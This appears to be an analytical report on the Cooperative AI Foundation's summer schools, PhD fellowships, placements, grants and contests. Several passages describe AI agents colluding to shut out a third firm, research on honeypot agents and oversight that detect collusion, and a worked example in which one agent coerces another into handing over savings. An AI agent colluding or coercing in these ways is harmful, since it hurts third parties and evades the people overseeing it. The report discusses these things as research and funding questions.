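Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral student, published *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) two days after the Marlow school ended. The account agrees on most points with the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), which describes talks, office hours, lively poster sessions, team projects and a deliberate mix of disciplines. Chacon-Chamorro recalls people from machine learning, game theory, philosophy and the social sciences.

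The account also describes a team project. Chacon-Chamorro's group looked for a way to measure truthfulness by what an agent leaves out. At the dock, an agent could truthfully report that its firm had ordered three deliveries but omit that the firm had since cancelled one. The group found that detecting an omission is not enough, because an agent may leave something out to gain an advantage, for safety or by accident, and a tester has to work out which. The group did this work in a single closing session. In Toronto, projects took up about half the week, so the foundation's promise of more practical work in 2026 was a real change.

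The foundation described expert talks as "at the heart" of the programme, while Chacon-Chamorro was struck most by the community and by how many people were pursuing similar ideas. Chacon-Chamorro had already written a paper on how groups of AI agents keep cooperating through disruption, and presented that research as a poster, so the school encouraged someone already working in the field. Chacon-Chamorro mentions new collaborations but doesn't name any, and wrote the post just two days later, too soon to show whether they lasted.

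### The 74% figure

Of the 2024 attendees who responded, 74% reported more motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI, but neither the accounts nor Tilli's summary of the impact report gives the number of responses. The 74% would be 34 people if all 46 attendees responded, and 17 if half did. The foundation's write-ups of the 2025 and 2026 schools contain no comparable figure.

Because the question was about a change in feeling, the other 26% includes anyone who arrived fully committed and left just as committed, along with anyone the school put off. The figure could therefore understate how many attendees wanted such a career. It could also overstate the school's effect, for much the same reasons as the retreat survey. The question suited the students of 2024, who were still choosing a direction, but it would reveal much less about the people in Toronto, most of whom had already chosen.

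Aspen Digital, which also holds such events, surveyed participants directly after its meetings. Its *Two Years of Public AI* concludes that the organisation should also check in with them three to six months later. That would be long enough to learn whether a team project survived, but too soon to see an effect on someone's career. A useful follow-up would record each person's thesis topic, papers, co-authors and job before the school and again two and four years afterwards.

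Measuring the schools' effect would also require a comparison group, because many attendees would have entered the field anyway. The foundation could use the applicants it narrowly turned down, who resemble those it narrowly accepted. On the 2024 form, the foundation asked applicants to let it keep and monitor their details for up to seven years, to help it build a database of people in the field. With only 46 people in each group, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Combining the first three schools, with roughly 160 attendees and as many unsuccessful applicants, would lower that threshold to about 11 points, which is enough to detect a large effect.

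### Lectures and courses for people who stay at home

The foundation records the lectures and puts them on YouTube. Some also appear elsewhere. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists a 55-minute talk that Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave in Santa Cruz, under the title *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning*. Recordings cost little and can reach any number of people, but viewers miss the conversations that Chacon-Chamorro valued most.

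The online curriculum, which the foundation launched in 2024, requires more of its users. In *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a member of the foundation's staff wrote that the field had been confusing to enter because there was very little introductory material. The foundation used parts of the curriculum to prepare students for Santa Cruz, and Impact Academy India used a short section in a course on careers in AI safety.

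The current version has eight parts, from game theory to the ways cooperative AI could backfire. One part, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *4 Cooperative Agents*, has four and a half hours of required reading and exercises. In one of its examples, two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the Bach lover learns by trial and error and the other friend only ever chooses Stravinsky, the Bach lover is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to give it up. Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent chooses actions for what they will teach another agent. Opponent shaping could make other agents more cooperative, but in this example it only lets one friend get their way every time. In the last part, *8 Prioritisation*, learners draft their own research agenda, which doesn't have to be about cooperative AI.

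The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* expects little prior knowledge. Anyone can study the material alone, and the foundation also runs it as an eight-week course with a weekly discussion group, which takes about five hours a week. Past participants include a doctoral student in economics, a software engineer and a freelance journalist. The summer school now has less room for newcomers like these, so the course has taken over much of the job of introducing outsiders to the field. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August, so a beginner who completed it could attend a summer school in 2027 at the earliest.

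## PhD fellowships and research placements

The Cooperative AI Foundation launched a fellowship for doctoral students in autumn 2024. In the 2024 accounts, the trustees say the fellowship's main purpose is to support junior researchers who want to focus on cooperative AI during a PhD. A secondary aim is to make the foundation better known to students and their supervisors. The foundation also helps pay for shorter research placements run by other organisations.

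### What a fellow receives

Fellows receive money for conferences and computing, and invitations to the foundation's events, including some private ones and some for senior researchers. In the first two years, some also received a living stipend of up to $40,000 a year. The first cohort had 16 people: eight "scholars", who received the full funding package, and eight "affiliates", who received everything except the stipend.

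The stipend tops up a student's other funding. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's example, a student with $25,000 from another source would get $15,000, while one with $40,000 would get nothing for living costs but could still hold the fellowship. Some affiliates may therefore have had good funding already, though the trustees don't explain how they divided the cohort.

For the first two rounds, applicants sent a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and a few short answers. Foundation staff screened the applications and then reviewed the better ones, with help from outside researchers. For each proposal, the foundation asks how much the results would matter to society, whether the student could do the work, whether someone else would soon do something very similar, and whether the research could cause harm.

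The question about similar work covers whether anyone else would do the research, but not whether the student would do it without the fellowship. The foundation can therefore select neglected research very well and still change little about what its fellows do.

The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, and it gives lower marks to work in which all the agents share a goal. In the first two calls, it preferred very large-scale problems and gave coordination between self-driving cars as an example of a problem that was too narrow. Dafoe and colleagues had introduced the field with the example of a self-driving car changing lanes four years before the first call.

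### Applications and acceptance rates

The foundation has published two figures for the number of applications in the first round. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reported 177. The trustees later gave 150 in the accounts, as did Tilli in the summary of the impact report. The lower figure may leave out incomplete or ineligible applications, but the foundation has not explained the difference.

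In *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the foundation reported 240 applications for the second round, an increase of 35%. That fits a first-round total of 177. If the first round had drawn 150 applications, the increase would have been 60%.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Living stipend** | Up to $40,000 a year for some | Up to $40,000 a year for some | None |
| **Tuition fees** | Paid where required | Not paid | Not paid |
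| **Length** | Renewed yearly during the PhD | Up to three years | One year, can be extended |
| **Applications** | 177 (or 150) | 240 | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| **Fellows** | 16 | 14 | Not yet chosen |
| **Acceptance rate** | 9.0% (or 10.7%) | 5.8% | Not yet known |

Strong candidates had a better chance of winning the fellowship than these rates suggest. At the first stage in 2024, the foundation judged only 30% of applications to be both relevant and of high quality, which is 45 people out of 150, or 53 out of 177. Roughly one in three of those who passed this stage therefore became a fellow.

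The number of stipends probably fell sharply in the second year. The foundation described the 2026 scholars as among the top 1% of applicants. Taken literally, that means two, or at most three, of the 240 applicants, compared with eight scholars the year before.

The foundation took the quality of the proposals as a sign of "rapidly growing interest in cooperative AI", and the rise in applications partly supports that. But the programme was unknown at the time of the first call, and most new fellowships attract more applicants once a first cohort has advertised them.

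### The end of the living stipend

The foundation has dropped the living stipend for new fellows in 2027 and will not cover their tuition or living costs that year, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Each new fellow will receive $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, such as exercise or software. Small equipment grants are also available. Applicants no longer need reference letters.

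A student with a stipend of $40,000 or more loses nothing by the change, but new fellows with less will get no top-up.

The change could save a lot of money: eight scholars on the maximum stipend would cost $320,000 a year before tuition, while 14 fellows would cost $106,400 if they spent their full 2027 budgets. The foundation gives no reason for the change. Its main donor's four-year commitment is at or near its end, which would make it difficult to promise students several years of living costs. The new one-year term fits that explanation. The foundation also plans to revise its research priorities in 2027 and may not want to commit large sums before it does.

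The change matters most for people who have not yet started a doctorate. At least seven of the 30 fellows chosen so far were in that position, including a final-year undergraduate at Harvard and a master's student in Latvia. A stipend, unlike a conference budget, can make it possible for them to do a doctorate on cooperative AI instead of taking a funded place on another subject.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also narrowed its description of a typical problem. In the 2026 call, such a problem could involve several AI agents, or several people and one AI system, but the equivalent passage for 2027 mentions only several AI agents. The foundation still welcomes proposals on any cooperation problem involving AI, but a student who wants to build tools for public debate might reasonably wonder whether to apply. At least three of the 2026 fellows work on such tools.

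### What the fellows work on

Many of the projects concern collusion, in which AI agents cooperate in ways that harm other people. For example, the two agents at the loading dock could shut out a third firm without ever exchanging a message that a person would recognise as an agreement, and a tester who sees only the bookings could mistake the pattern for coincidence.

Aashiq Muhamed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, is building tests to look inside the models for the mechanisms behind such behaviour. Another 2026 fellow plans to use honeypot agents, decoys that probe the other agents for signs of collusion.

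Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, a member of the first cohort, studies offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to cooperate from recorded data. An agent at the dock could learn from last year's bookings instead of by making mistakes on real deliveries. But the records show how the other firm reacted to the old agent, and that firm may react differently to a new one.

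Other fellows study how AI could help groups of people agree. One plans to use reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Others work on game theory, social norms and agents that imitate human behaviour. Nearly all the fellows are in computer science or a related subject.

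### Whether the fellowship changes a student's topic

Most fellows had already chosen to work on topics related to cooperative AI before the fellowship. Of the 16 people in the first cohort, about twelve describe work on interacting agents or group decisions in their biographies. The other four, Karim Abdel Sadek, Marwa Abdulhai, Zora Che and Rachel Freedman, had worked mainly on single AI systems or on how a system deals with its users. In the 2026 cohort, all but one of the biographies mention multiple agents or group decisions. Fellows wrote the biographies for the announcements after they had won, so they had some reason to stress how well their work fitted the fellowship.

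The selection criteria make this outcome likely. The foundation looks for skill, experience and a clear commitment to problems involving several agents, and students who already work on such problems can show all three.

Some fellows also had ties to the foundation. Chandler Smith was already one of its research engineers when it announced the first cohort. Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker belonged to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which the foundation's first grant had helped to create. In the second cohort, Alistair Letcher and Shashank Reddy Chirra are students of Jakob Foerster, who, like Conitzer, advises the foundation. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and some may show that earlier spending worked, but they mean that not all 30 fellows are new to the field.

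Even Freedman, one of the four with a different background, had lectured on social choice at the foundation's summer school in June 2024. *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024), an announcement from Freedman's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, is better evidence for the fellowship's secondary aim of making the foundation known in universities.

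Niklas Lauffer, another Berkeley student in the first cohort, named the community as the best part of the fellowship in an interview for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*. The fellows met at conferences, kept in touch by video and commented on each other's projects, which helped because few people work on similar problems.

Lauffer studied systems of several agents throughout the PhD, which ran from 2021 to May 2026 according to Lauffer's CV. Lauffer received the fellowship in the last year and a half of the PhD, too late for it to have determined the topic, and already held a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Lauffer has since taken a job at Google DeepMind, working on the safety of agents that act in the real world, and considers interaction between agents a critical part of that work. The Cooperative AI Foundation may therefore have helped to keep a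 researcher close to the field, though one interview on its own website is too little evidence to be sure.

The fellowship's main effect may be to keep people in the field. Fellows may change topics, but the foundation renews its support only if their research stays within cooperative AI. Under the earlier terms, a scholar who moved to another subject could lose $40,000 a year, which is a strong reason to stay. A fellow on the 2027 terms would lose $7,600 in budgets, which many supervisors could replace.

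As with the summer schools, applicants who were narrowly rejected could serve as a comparison group. About 30 to 37 people passed the first stage in 2024 but did not become fellows. If most of them write theses on cooperative AI anyway, the fellowship changed few fellows' thesis topics.

### Places on other organisations' programmes

The foundation supports some junior researchers through programmes that already have mentors and staff. It also added an early-career track to its research grants in 2025.

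One partner is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs promising researchers with mentors in AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* that it paid $34,147 for two scholars in 2024 and 2025, about $17,000 each. Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington supervised both.

Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language model agent has, as a step towards detecting power-seeking agents. Zora Che examined how well language models assess their own knowledge and that of other models. This matters when several models pool their answers, because a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence can mislead the others. Both scholars stayed for the programme's extension phase, hoping to publish papers.

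Che also joined the first cohort of PhD fellows. Che had previously researched watermarks for AI-generated text, fairness, and how language models withstand attacks, so Che is perhaps the best candidate for someone the foundation encouraged to change direction. But Che could equally have become interested in cooperative AI before applying to both programmes.

The second partner was PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that looks for parallels between intelligence in nature and in machines. The foundation supports a cooperative AI track in the PIBBSS fellowship. On that track, Edward Hughes, one of the foundation's advisers, mentored Aron Vallinder, who studied how norms of cooperation develop and persist in populations of language model agents. The agents played economic games such as the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all pay into a shared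 pot, but each player does better by not paying.

### The Cape Town fellowship

The largest placement programme so far was the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which brought ten people to Cape Town for three months between January and April 2026. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit, ran it using methods that PIBBSS had developed. The foundation supplied money, research oversight and contacts with mentors, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative provided an academic base.

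The organisers wanted to develop African researchers and to offer a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States, including for people who struggle to get visas there. The fellows came from eight countries, among them South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised flights, accommodation and $3,000 a month to people at any stage of their careers.

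More than 1,000 people applied, according to the organisers' appeal for funds on Manifund, a public fundraising website for charitable projects. About one in 100 got a place, whereas the PhD fellowship had accepted about one in 17 applicants that winter. The two rates are not directly comparable because anyone could apply for the three paid months in Cape Town, while the fellowship was only open to current or incoming doctoral students. Many of the Cape Town applicants may have wanted any job in AI safety.

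Each place cost about $20,500. Of that, 46% went on stipends, 10% on accommodation and 9% on research managers' salaries. The rest covered items such as travel, meals, administration and a reserve.

The foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raised another $35,000, though they expected it to waive the condition. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000. Together, these would pay for the six places the organisers could afford when they appealed for funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and the computing company Lambda provided processors.

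The university had advertised 12 places, and the organisers had room for 15. Five more fellows would have cost about $102,500. The programme had over 1,000 applicants, so money almost certainly limited it more than a lack of candidates did.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) names eight mentors, including Conitzer, Kleiman-Weiner, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto. All eight have also spoken in the foundation's online seminars. A new group in Cape Town would have found it hard to recruit them on its own, so the foundation's contacts probably helped the programme as much as its funding did.

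Two of the PhD fellows also helped run it, Formanek as a research manager and Berker as an assistant mentor. This is one of the few visible cases of people from one of the foundation's programmes training newcomers in another.

More than 80 guests came to the closing event, where some of the fellows presented their work:

- Omer Abead presented a way to test whether agents know when to share private information. An agent at the dock might need to reveal that a delivery will spoil, for example, but has no reason to name the customer.
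- Akash Kundu studied cooperation between agents that resemble each other. If both agents at the dock run almost the same software, each can expect the other to choose as it does. They then face a choice between £3,000 each for honest booking and £1,000 each for padding, so honesty pays. The argument weakens as the two programs become less alike.
- Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, the debate system that also featured at the Seoul workshop in July.

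Habermolt's appearance in Seoul is the best public sign that a project continued after the fellowship ended. AI Safety South Africa has put the fellows' posters online and published an impact report. Its director, Leo Hyams, called the programme "a great success" on the Manifund page. The posters show that the fellows finished a piece of work in three months, which is a fair test of a short placement. It will take longer to learn how many of the ten fellows stay in research or in Africa.

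Cape Town already has another fellowship, for AI safety in general. According to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, about 20 researchers are to spend November 2026 to February 2027 there on projects that connect their own disciplines with AI safety. So the organisers' hope of making Cape Town a centre for AI safety has progressed faster than the narrower aim of building up cooperative AI there.

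## The research grants and how proposals are chosen

University research grants are the foundation's largest single expense. In 2024 they cost £678,818, or 39% of its spending, compared with £278,142 for the PhD fellowships. The grants went to three projects, though the foundation had wanted to fund more.

### From proposal to decision

The foundation launched a new grant programme in 2024, with four deadlines between January and October. Every applicant sent a full proposal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, which its grants director Cecilia Tilli wrote that December, describes what happened next:

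1. Staff screened out proposals that did not fit the scope.
2. Technical staff, later joined by paid contractors, reviewed the rest and chose which to send to outside experts.
3. External researchers, most of them volunteers, reviewed those.
4. A grantmaking committee of the foundation's advisers, with other senior researchers standing in when advisers were busy, made recommendations.
5. The trustees took the final decision on any grant above £50,000, and the foundation's executives on smaller ones.

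From the third deadline onward, the committee also checked the internal reviews and could overrule them. The foundation added this step after comments from the trustees, and each of the two committee stages slowed the process by about a week.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists five tests for a grant proposal: importance, feasibility, neglectedness, possible harm and reasonable cost. The first four also apply to fellowship proposals. Universities may add no more than 10% to a project's direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration.

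### Three grants from 350 applications

The foundation received a little more than 350 applications in 2024 and funded three, worth £657,000, for an acceptance rate of about 0.9%. It had also asked two applicants, who wanted about £170,000 between them, to revise their proposals. If both succeeded, the rate would be 1.4%. By comparison, Climate Change AI (2026), a non-profit that funds work on AI and the climate, chose 12 projects from over 400 submissions, or just under 3%.

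The Cooperative AI Foundation does not name the three winners in its accounts, but the payments suggest they were Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty at Michigan, Max Kleiman-Weiner at Washington, and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard. Those grants total $854,705, or about £657,000 at that autumn's rate of roughly $1.30 to the pound.

The acceptance rate below 1% mostly reflects poor fit rather than fierce competition. Tilli reports that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope. If three quarters were, for example, about 88 remained, and three to five grants would be a rate of 3% to 6%. Many of the proposals within scope did not match the foundation's priorities either. The foundation spent less than half its grant budget, so a lack of money did not limit the number of grants.

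One cause was that the foundation had deliberately kept the call broad. Another was probably the field's name. *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the foundation's later guide for applicants, says that the foundation receives many out-of-scope applications to use AI in healthcare and agriculture. Someone who has never heard of mixed-motive settings could easily take "cooperative AI" to mean any AI that helps people. Tilli called the problem a communication failure by the foundation.

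The quality of the proposals was also a problem. The foundation funded three, but none as first submitted. One was revised before it was funded, and the other two were funded with conditions. The foundation also rejected several promising proposals and encouraged the applicants to resubmit, but none did.

The process wasted a lot of work. If each proposal took 20 hours to write, the unsuccessful ones took almost 7,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers spent time on weak proposals because the foundation's policy was to advance anything doubtful to the next stage. The foundation also wrote detailed feedback for many rejected applicants, who often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance. The 350 applications therefore include some repeats.

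### The changes for 2025

For 2025 the foundation replaced the full proposal with a two-stage process. Applicants first sent a pre-proposal of up to two pages with a budget estimate. The foundation then invited a small number to write a full proposal, gave them reviewers' comments and let them revise before the final decision. It also cut the planned number of rounds from four a year to two and stopped promising feedback to applicants rejected at the first stage.

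The Cooperative AI Foundation also introduced an early-career track. Its *Research Grants 2025* offers up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months carried out mainly by one person. Most applicants should be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate. Reviewers consider both the project's merits and how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career. Before this track, the foundation had funded doctoral students and established professors but offered little for the years in between, when many researchers have to find a job and choose a long-term research subject.

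The foundation moved the final recommendations from the advisers' committee to its own staff. Advisers could still comment on the shortlist and make independent recommendations. Tilli argued that the advisers had other priorities, changed from round to round and did not have to answer for the results. Staff who handle every round can learn from their mistakes. The drawback is that a few people now have more influence over which ideas the field pursues, and the foundation had originally used outside advisers partly to prevent that.

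The foundation expected to cut its effort on the early stages by about 40%, and accepted that it would sometimes reject a good proposal too soon. Tilli argued that this would rarely happen to an exceptional proposal, because those are easy to identify. That is plausible for work in a familiar style, but less certain for an economist or a lawyer who has two pages to explain an unfamiliar method to machine learning researchers. The foundation could check by tracking which rejected pre-proposals later won funding elsewhere.

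The first round under the new rules closed on 18 January 2025 and seems to have gone better. A later version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* reports that the foundation postponed the next deadline to late 2025 or early 2026 because it had received so many strong proposals. By July the foundation had made the first early-career grant and four other grants that it had not yet described. It gives no number of applications for 2025, so the acceptance rate can't be compared with the year before.

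### What the foundation wants to fund

Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's researchers, lists the eight research areas that applicants had to choose from. The two high-priority areas were understanding and evaluating the capabilities that matter for cooperation, and doing the same for propensities. The other six were incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, collusion, the control of changing networks of agents, unequal information, and security among many agents.

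A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. For an agent at the loading dock, being able to work out whether a rival's large booking is padded is a capability. Padding its own bookings for a month after one suspicious booking by the rival shows a propensity, in this case vengefulness. Engineers need to measure both, because an agent may be able to cooperate and still not do so.

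The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that always booked honestly would save its firm nothing whenever the other agent padded its bookings, so no firm would keep using it. The foundation wants agents to have propensities that lead to good joint outcomes even when some other agents try to exploit them.

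The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* rules out settings where all the agents share a goal, and methods that only work if one designer controls every agent. Training both dock agents to maximise the firms' total savings would solve the dilemma, but rival firms would have no reason to accept it. The foundation also turns down most work on self-driving cars, social media, market efficiency and auctions, along with anything a company would probably pay for.

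These rules affect some disciplines more than others. The foundation says it has rejected many proposals that used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment, because reviewers doubted that the results would carry over to larger and more advanced systems. Economists who design auctions would need to show that their work applies to AI agents and to settings other than auctions.

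The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* sets further conditions for proposals to test AI agents. Applicants should specify which other agents the tested agent will meet, because an agent that works well with copies of itself may fail with unfamiliar ones. They also need to explain why better models won't soon reach the top score, for example because the test can be made harder. The second condition has become more important as models have improved, and it is hard to meet in a two-year project.

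### Seventeen published grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation described twelve grants in a list last updated in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. The table gives the year each project started.

| Start | Recipients | Institution | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Laboratory on game theory for advanced agents |
| 2021 | Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that learn among other learners |
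| 2023 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | The 2023 contest |
| 2023 | Akbir Khan | University College London | £10,000 | Opponent shaping in more complex games |
| 2023 | Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| 2023 | Wolfram Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | When large groups of agents learn to cooperate unprompted |
| 2023 | Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Cooperation and negotiation in language models |
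| 2024 | Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders that commit first so that others cooperate |
| 2024 | Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | Aligning an AI system with a whole group |
| 2024 | Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| 2024 | Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
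| 2024 | Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | How norms emerge among self-interested agents |
| 2024 | Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new partners |
| 2024 | Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard | $213,707 | Support for humanitarian negotiators |
| 2025 | Mia Taylor | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How agents acquire goals such as spite |
| 2025 | Sophia Hatz | Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | Measuring coercive capabilities |
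| 2025 | (Institute) | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Interacting agents and international security |

The 17 grants total about £2.85 million, at rates of $1.30, €1.20 and 13 kronor to the pound. The median is roughly £143,000, and the three largest account for 39% of the money. The first twelve grants average about £200,000 and the last five about £87,000. The last five include an early-career grant and a short scoping study, so the lower average may not reflect a lasting move towards smaller grants.

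Eleven of the grants, with 83% of the money, went to American universities, including three to Harvard. The other six went to Europe. Anyone in the world may apply, but no recipient on the list is based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

About a quarter of the money went to projects centred on people's judgements, preferences or negotiations. About a third went to measuring cooperation between AI agents or building environments to test it. Nearly all the rest paid for theory and methods of training agents.

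Three of the foundation's seven advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, share in grants worth 32% of the total. All three grants began before the advisers took up formal roles in 2024, and in a small field a funder will naturally ask its grantees for advice. But advisers, unlike staff and trustees, can still apply for grants. The foundation says outside reviewers play an important role when they do.

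The first grant also shows how hard it is to credit the foundation with a result. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory, it said that its own donor, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, would give another $3 million. The foundation's share was one seventh of the combined funding, and the donor might well have created the laboratory without the foundation.

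### The joint call of 2026

In June 2026, the foundation launched a call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, with additional support from Google's charity, Google.org. The call offers up to $10 million, about 2.7 times the value of all 17 published grants. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the company had focused for the past decade on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

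Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, runs the call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out two tiers, both for projects of one or two years. The first tier offers up to $300,000 for pilot studies and other focused work, and the second offers $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects. The full sum would pay for ten projects at the second tier's maximum or 33 at the first tier's. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project, and independent researchers need a non-profit to manage the money.

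The call is about systems in which many owners' agents interact, as if thousands of firms' agents were booking slots at every dock in a country. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the questions into four groups:

- **Testbeds.** How can researchers build realistic simulations of many advanced agents with tools, memory and money, and how can they tell when the results apply outside the simulation?
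- **Networks of agents.** How do the traits of single agents shape the behaviour of the whole? When do failures spread, and when does a group acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has?
- **Infrastructure.** How can agents prove who they are, build a reputation and make binding agreements? A haulier with a bad record is stuck with it, but the owner of a badly behaved agent could delete it and start a copy under a new name.
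- **Oversight.** How can people detect collusion, trace a failure back to the agent that caused it, and stop it from spreading?

The funders describe the lack of realistic testbeds as the first major bottleneck, and prefer depth in one group to a little of everything.

The scope is narrower than the foundation's own. It excludes AI that helps people cooperate, which was one of the eight areas in 2025 and the subject of that year's retreat. It also excludes "toy systems", including classical games like the prisoner's dilemma, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to advanced agents in realistic settings. Procaccia's and Doshi-Velez's projects would probably not have qualified, and Barfuss would have had difficulty qualifying. The partners say they left out some topics because other programmes cover them, but theorists who can't afford to run large numbers of language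 model agents now have fewer places to apply.

The foundation has not published its share of the $10 million. Each partner may set its own conditions for the projects it funds. The call closed on 8 August according to its own page, or 9 August according to the foundation's announcement. Decisions were due in the autumn. As of 26 October, the foundation's blog had listed no awards.

### The dual-use objection

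Paying for research on cooperation could make AI systems better at harming people, because many of the skills that help them cooperate also help them do harm. In the earlier example of the two firms at the dock, an agent could use a program that books honestly if the other agent uses it too. A's agent could add a condition that it will book honestly only if B does the same and hands over £1,500 of its savings, and will otherwise pad. B keeps £1,500 if it accepts, but if it refuses it can save at most £1,000, by padding as well. B therefore pays, and A ends up with £4,500.

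A's agent used commitment to take half of B's savings. If it had understood B better, it could have worked out that B would pay almost £2,000. The two firms still save £6,000 together, the most they can, so a test that measured only total savings would rate the agents as perfect cooperators.

In response, the foundation aims for differential progress, which means advancing cooperative skills faster than dual-use ones. Its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* tell applicants to make clear that their work should benefit society overall. The foundation is especially cautious about opponent shaping and methods that let agents reward or punish each other. Its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* calls both potentially dual-use and says the foundation will not fund such work if the risks outweigh the benefits.

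Reviewers can apply this standard to clear cases, such as rejecting a plan to build a more persuasive blackmailer or accepting a tool that detects collusion. For methods that reward, punish or shape other agents, the foundation also gives them a test of whether the outcome would be good if everyone adopted the method. The simple program passes because two firms that use it save £6,000. A's version fails because, if both agents demand £1,500 and neither will pay, both pad and the total falls to £2,000.

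This check works for a finished method but helps less in judging what others will do with the knowledge behind it. Publishing the honest program also gives A's programmer most of what is needed to write the other one. To predict the overall effect, a reviewer would have to know who will use the work, for what, and how soon someone else would have discovered it, and nobody can estimate that well from a proposal of a few pages.

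The foundation seems to know this. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research on how far beneficial cooperative skills can be developed ahead of harmful ones. The foundation's first early-career grant went to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala, to find ways of measuring coercive capabilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation. The foundation is asking reviewers to apply a standard while it pays others to find out whether that standard can work. This is reasonable in a young field, but the standard cannot yet offer much protection. Tilli's explanation of why proposals failed in 2024 covers scope, priorities and quality, and does not mention any that the foundation rejected as too dangerous.

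The partners' selection criteria for the 2026 call exclude any project whose main contribution is a more capable system, including one that is better at cooperating, if safety comes second. The criteria do not include a separate test for harm. A reviewer can judge a project's main contribution from the proposal far more easily than its eventual effect on the world. The rule still allows tests for deception or collusion, which someone could later use to train agents to deceive or collude better.

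The partners also favour commitments with safeguards, such as promises that bind each side only if the other is also bound and that the parties can verifiably revoke. Researchers could test such designs before anyone uses them. The tests would need to include demands like A's, because A's offer also binds each side only if the other accepts.

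## The 2023 Melting Pot contest for reinforcement learning agents

In the autumn of 2023, the foundation, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public contest for AI agents that can cooperate with strangers, as part of the NeurIPS conference. The winning team used hand-written rules and beat teams that had trained their agents with reinforcement learning. The highest-scoring agents often worked well with each other but left everyone else in the game worse off, which the organisers had not wanted to reward.

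The contest offered $10,000 in prizes, half of it for first place. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page also lists up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants for entrants from underrepresented groups. The foundation hoped to encourage better agents and build agreement on how to measure cooperation.

### Substrates, populations and scenarios

The organisers used Melting Pot, a collection of simple two-dimensional games that DeepMind had built for testing groups of agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explained its purpose with the example of a self-driving car company. The company can't know whether its cars will be rare or will make up most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases, among human drivers and rival cars they have never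 encountered.

Each game's substrate is its map, objects and rules, without the players. An entrant trains a group of agents, called the focal population, on the substrate. The organisers supply the other players, called the background population. A substrate with a particular background population is a scenario.

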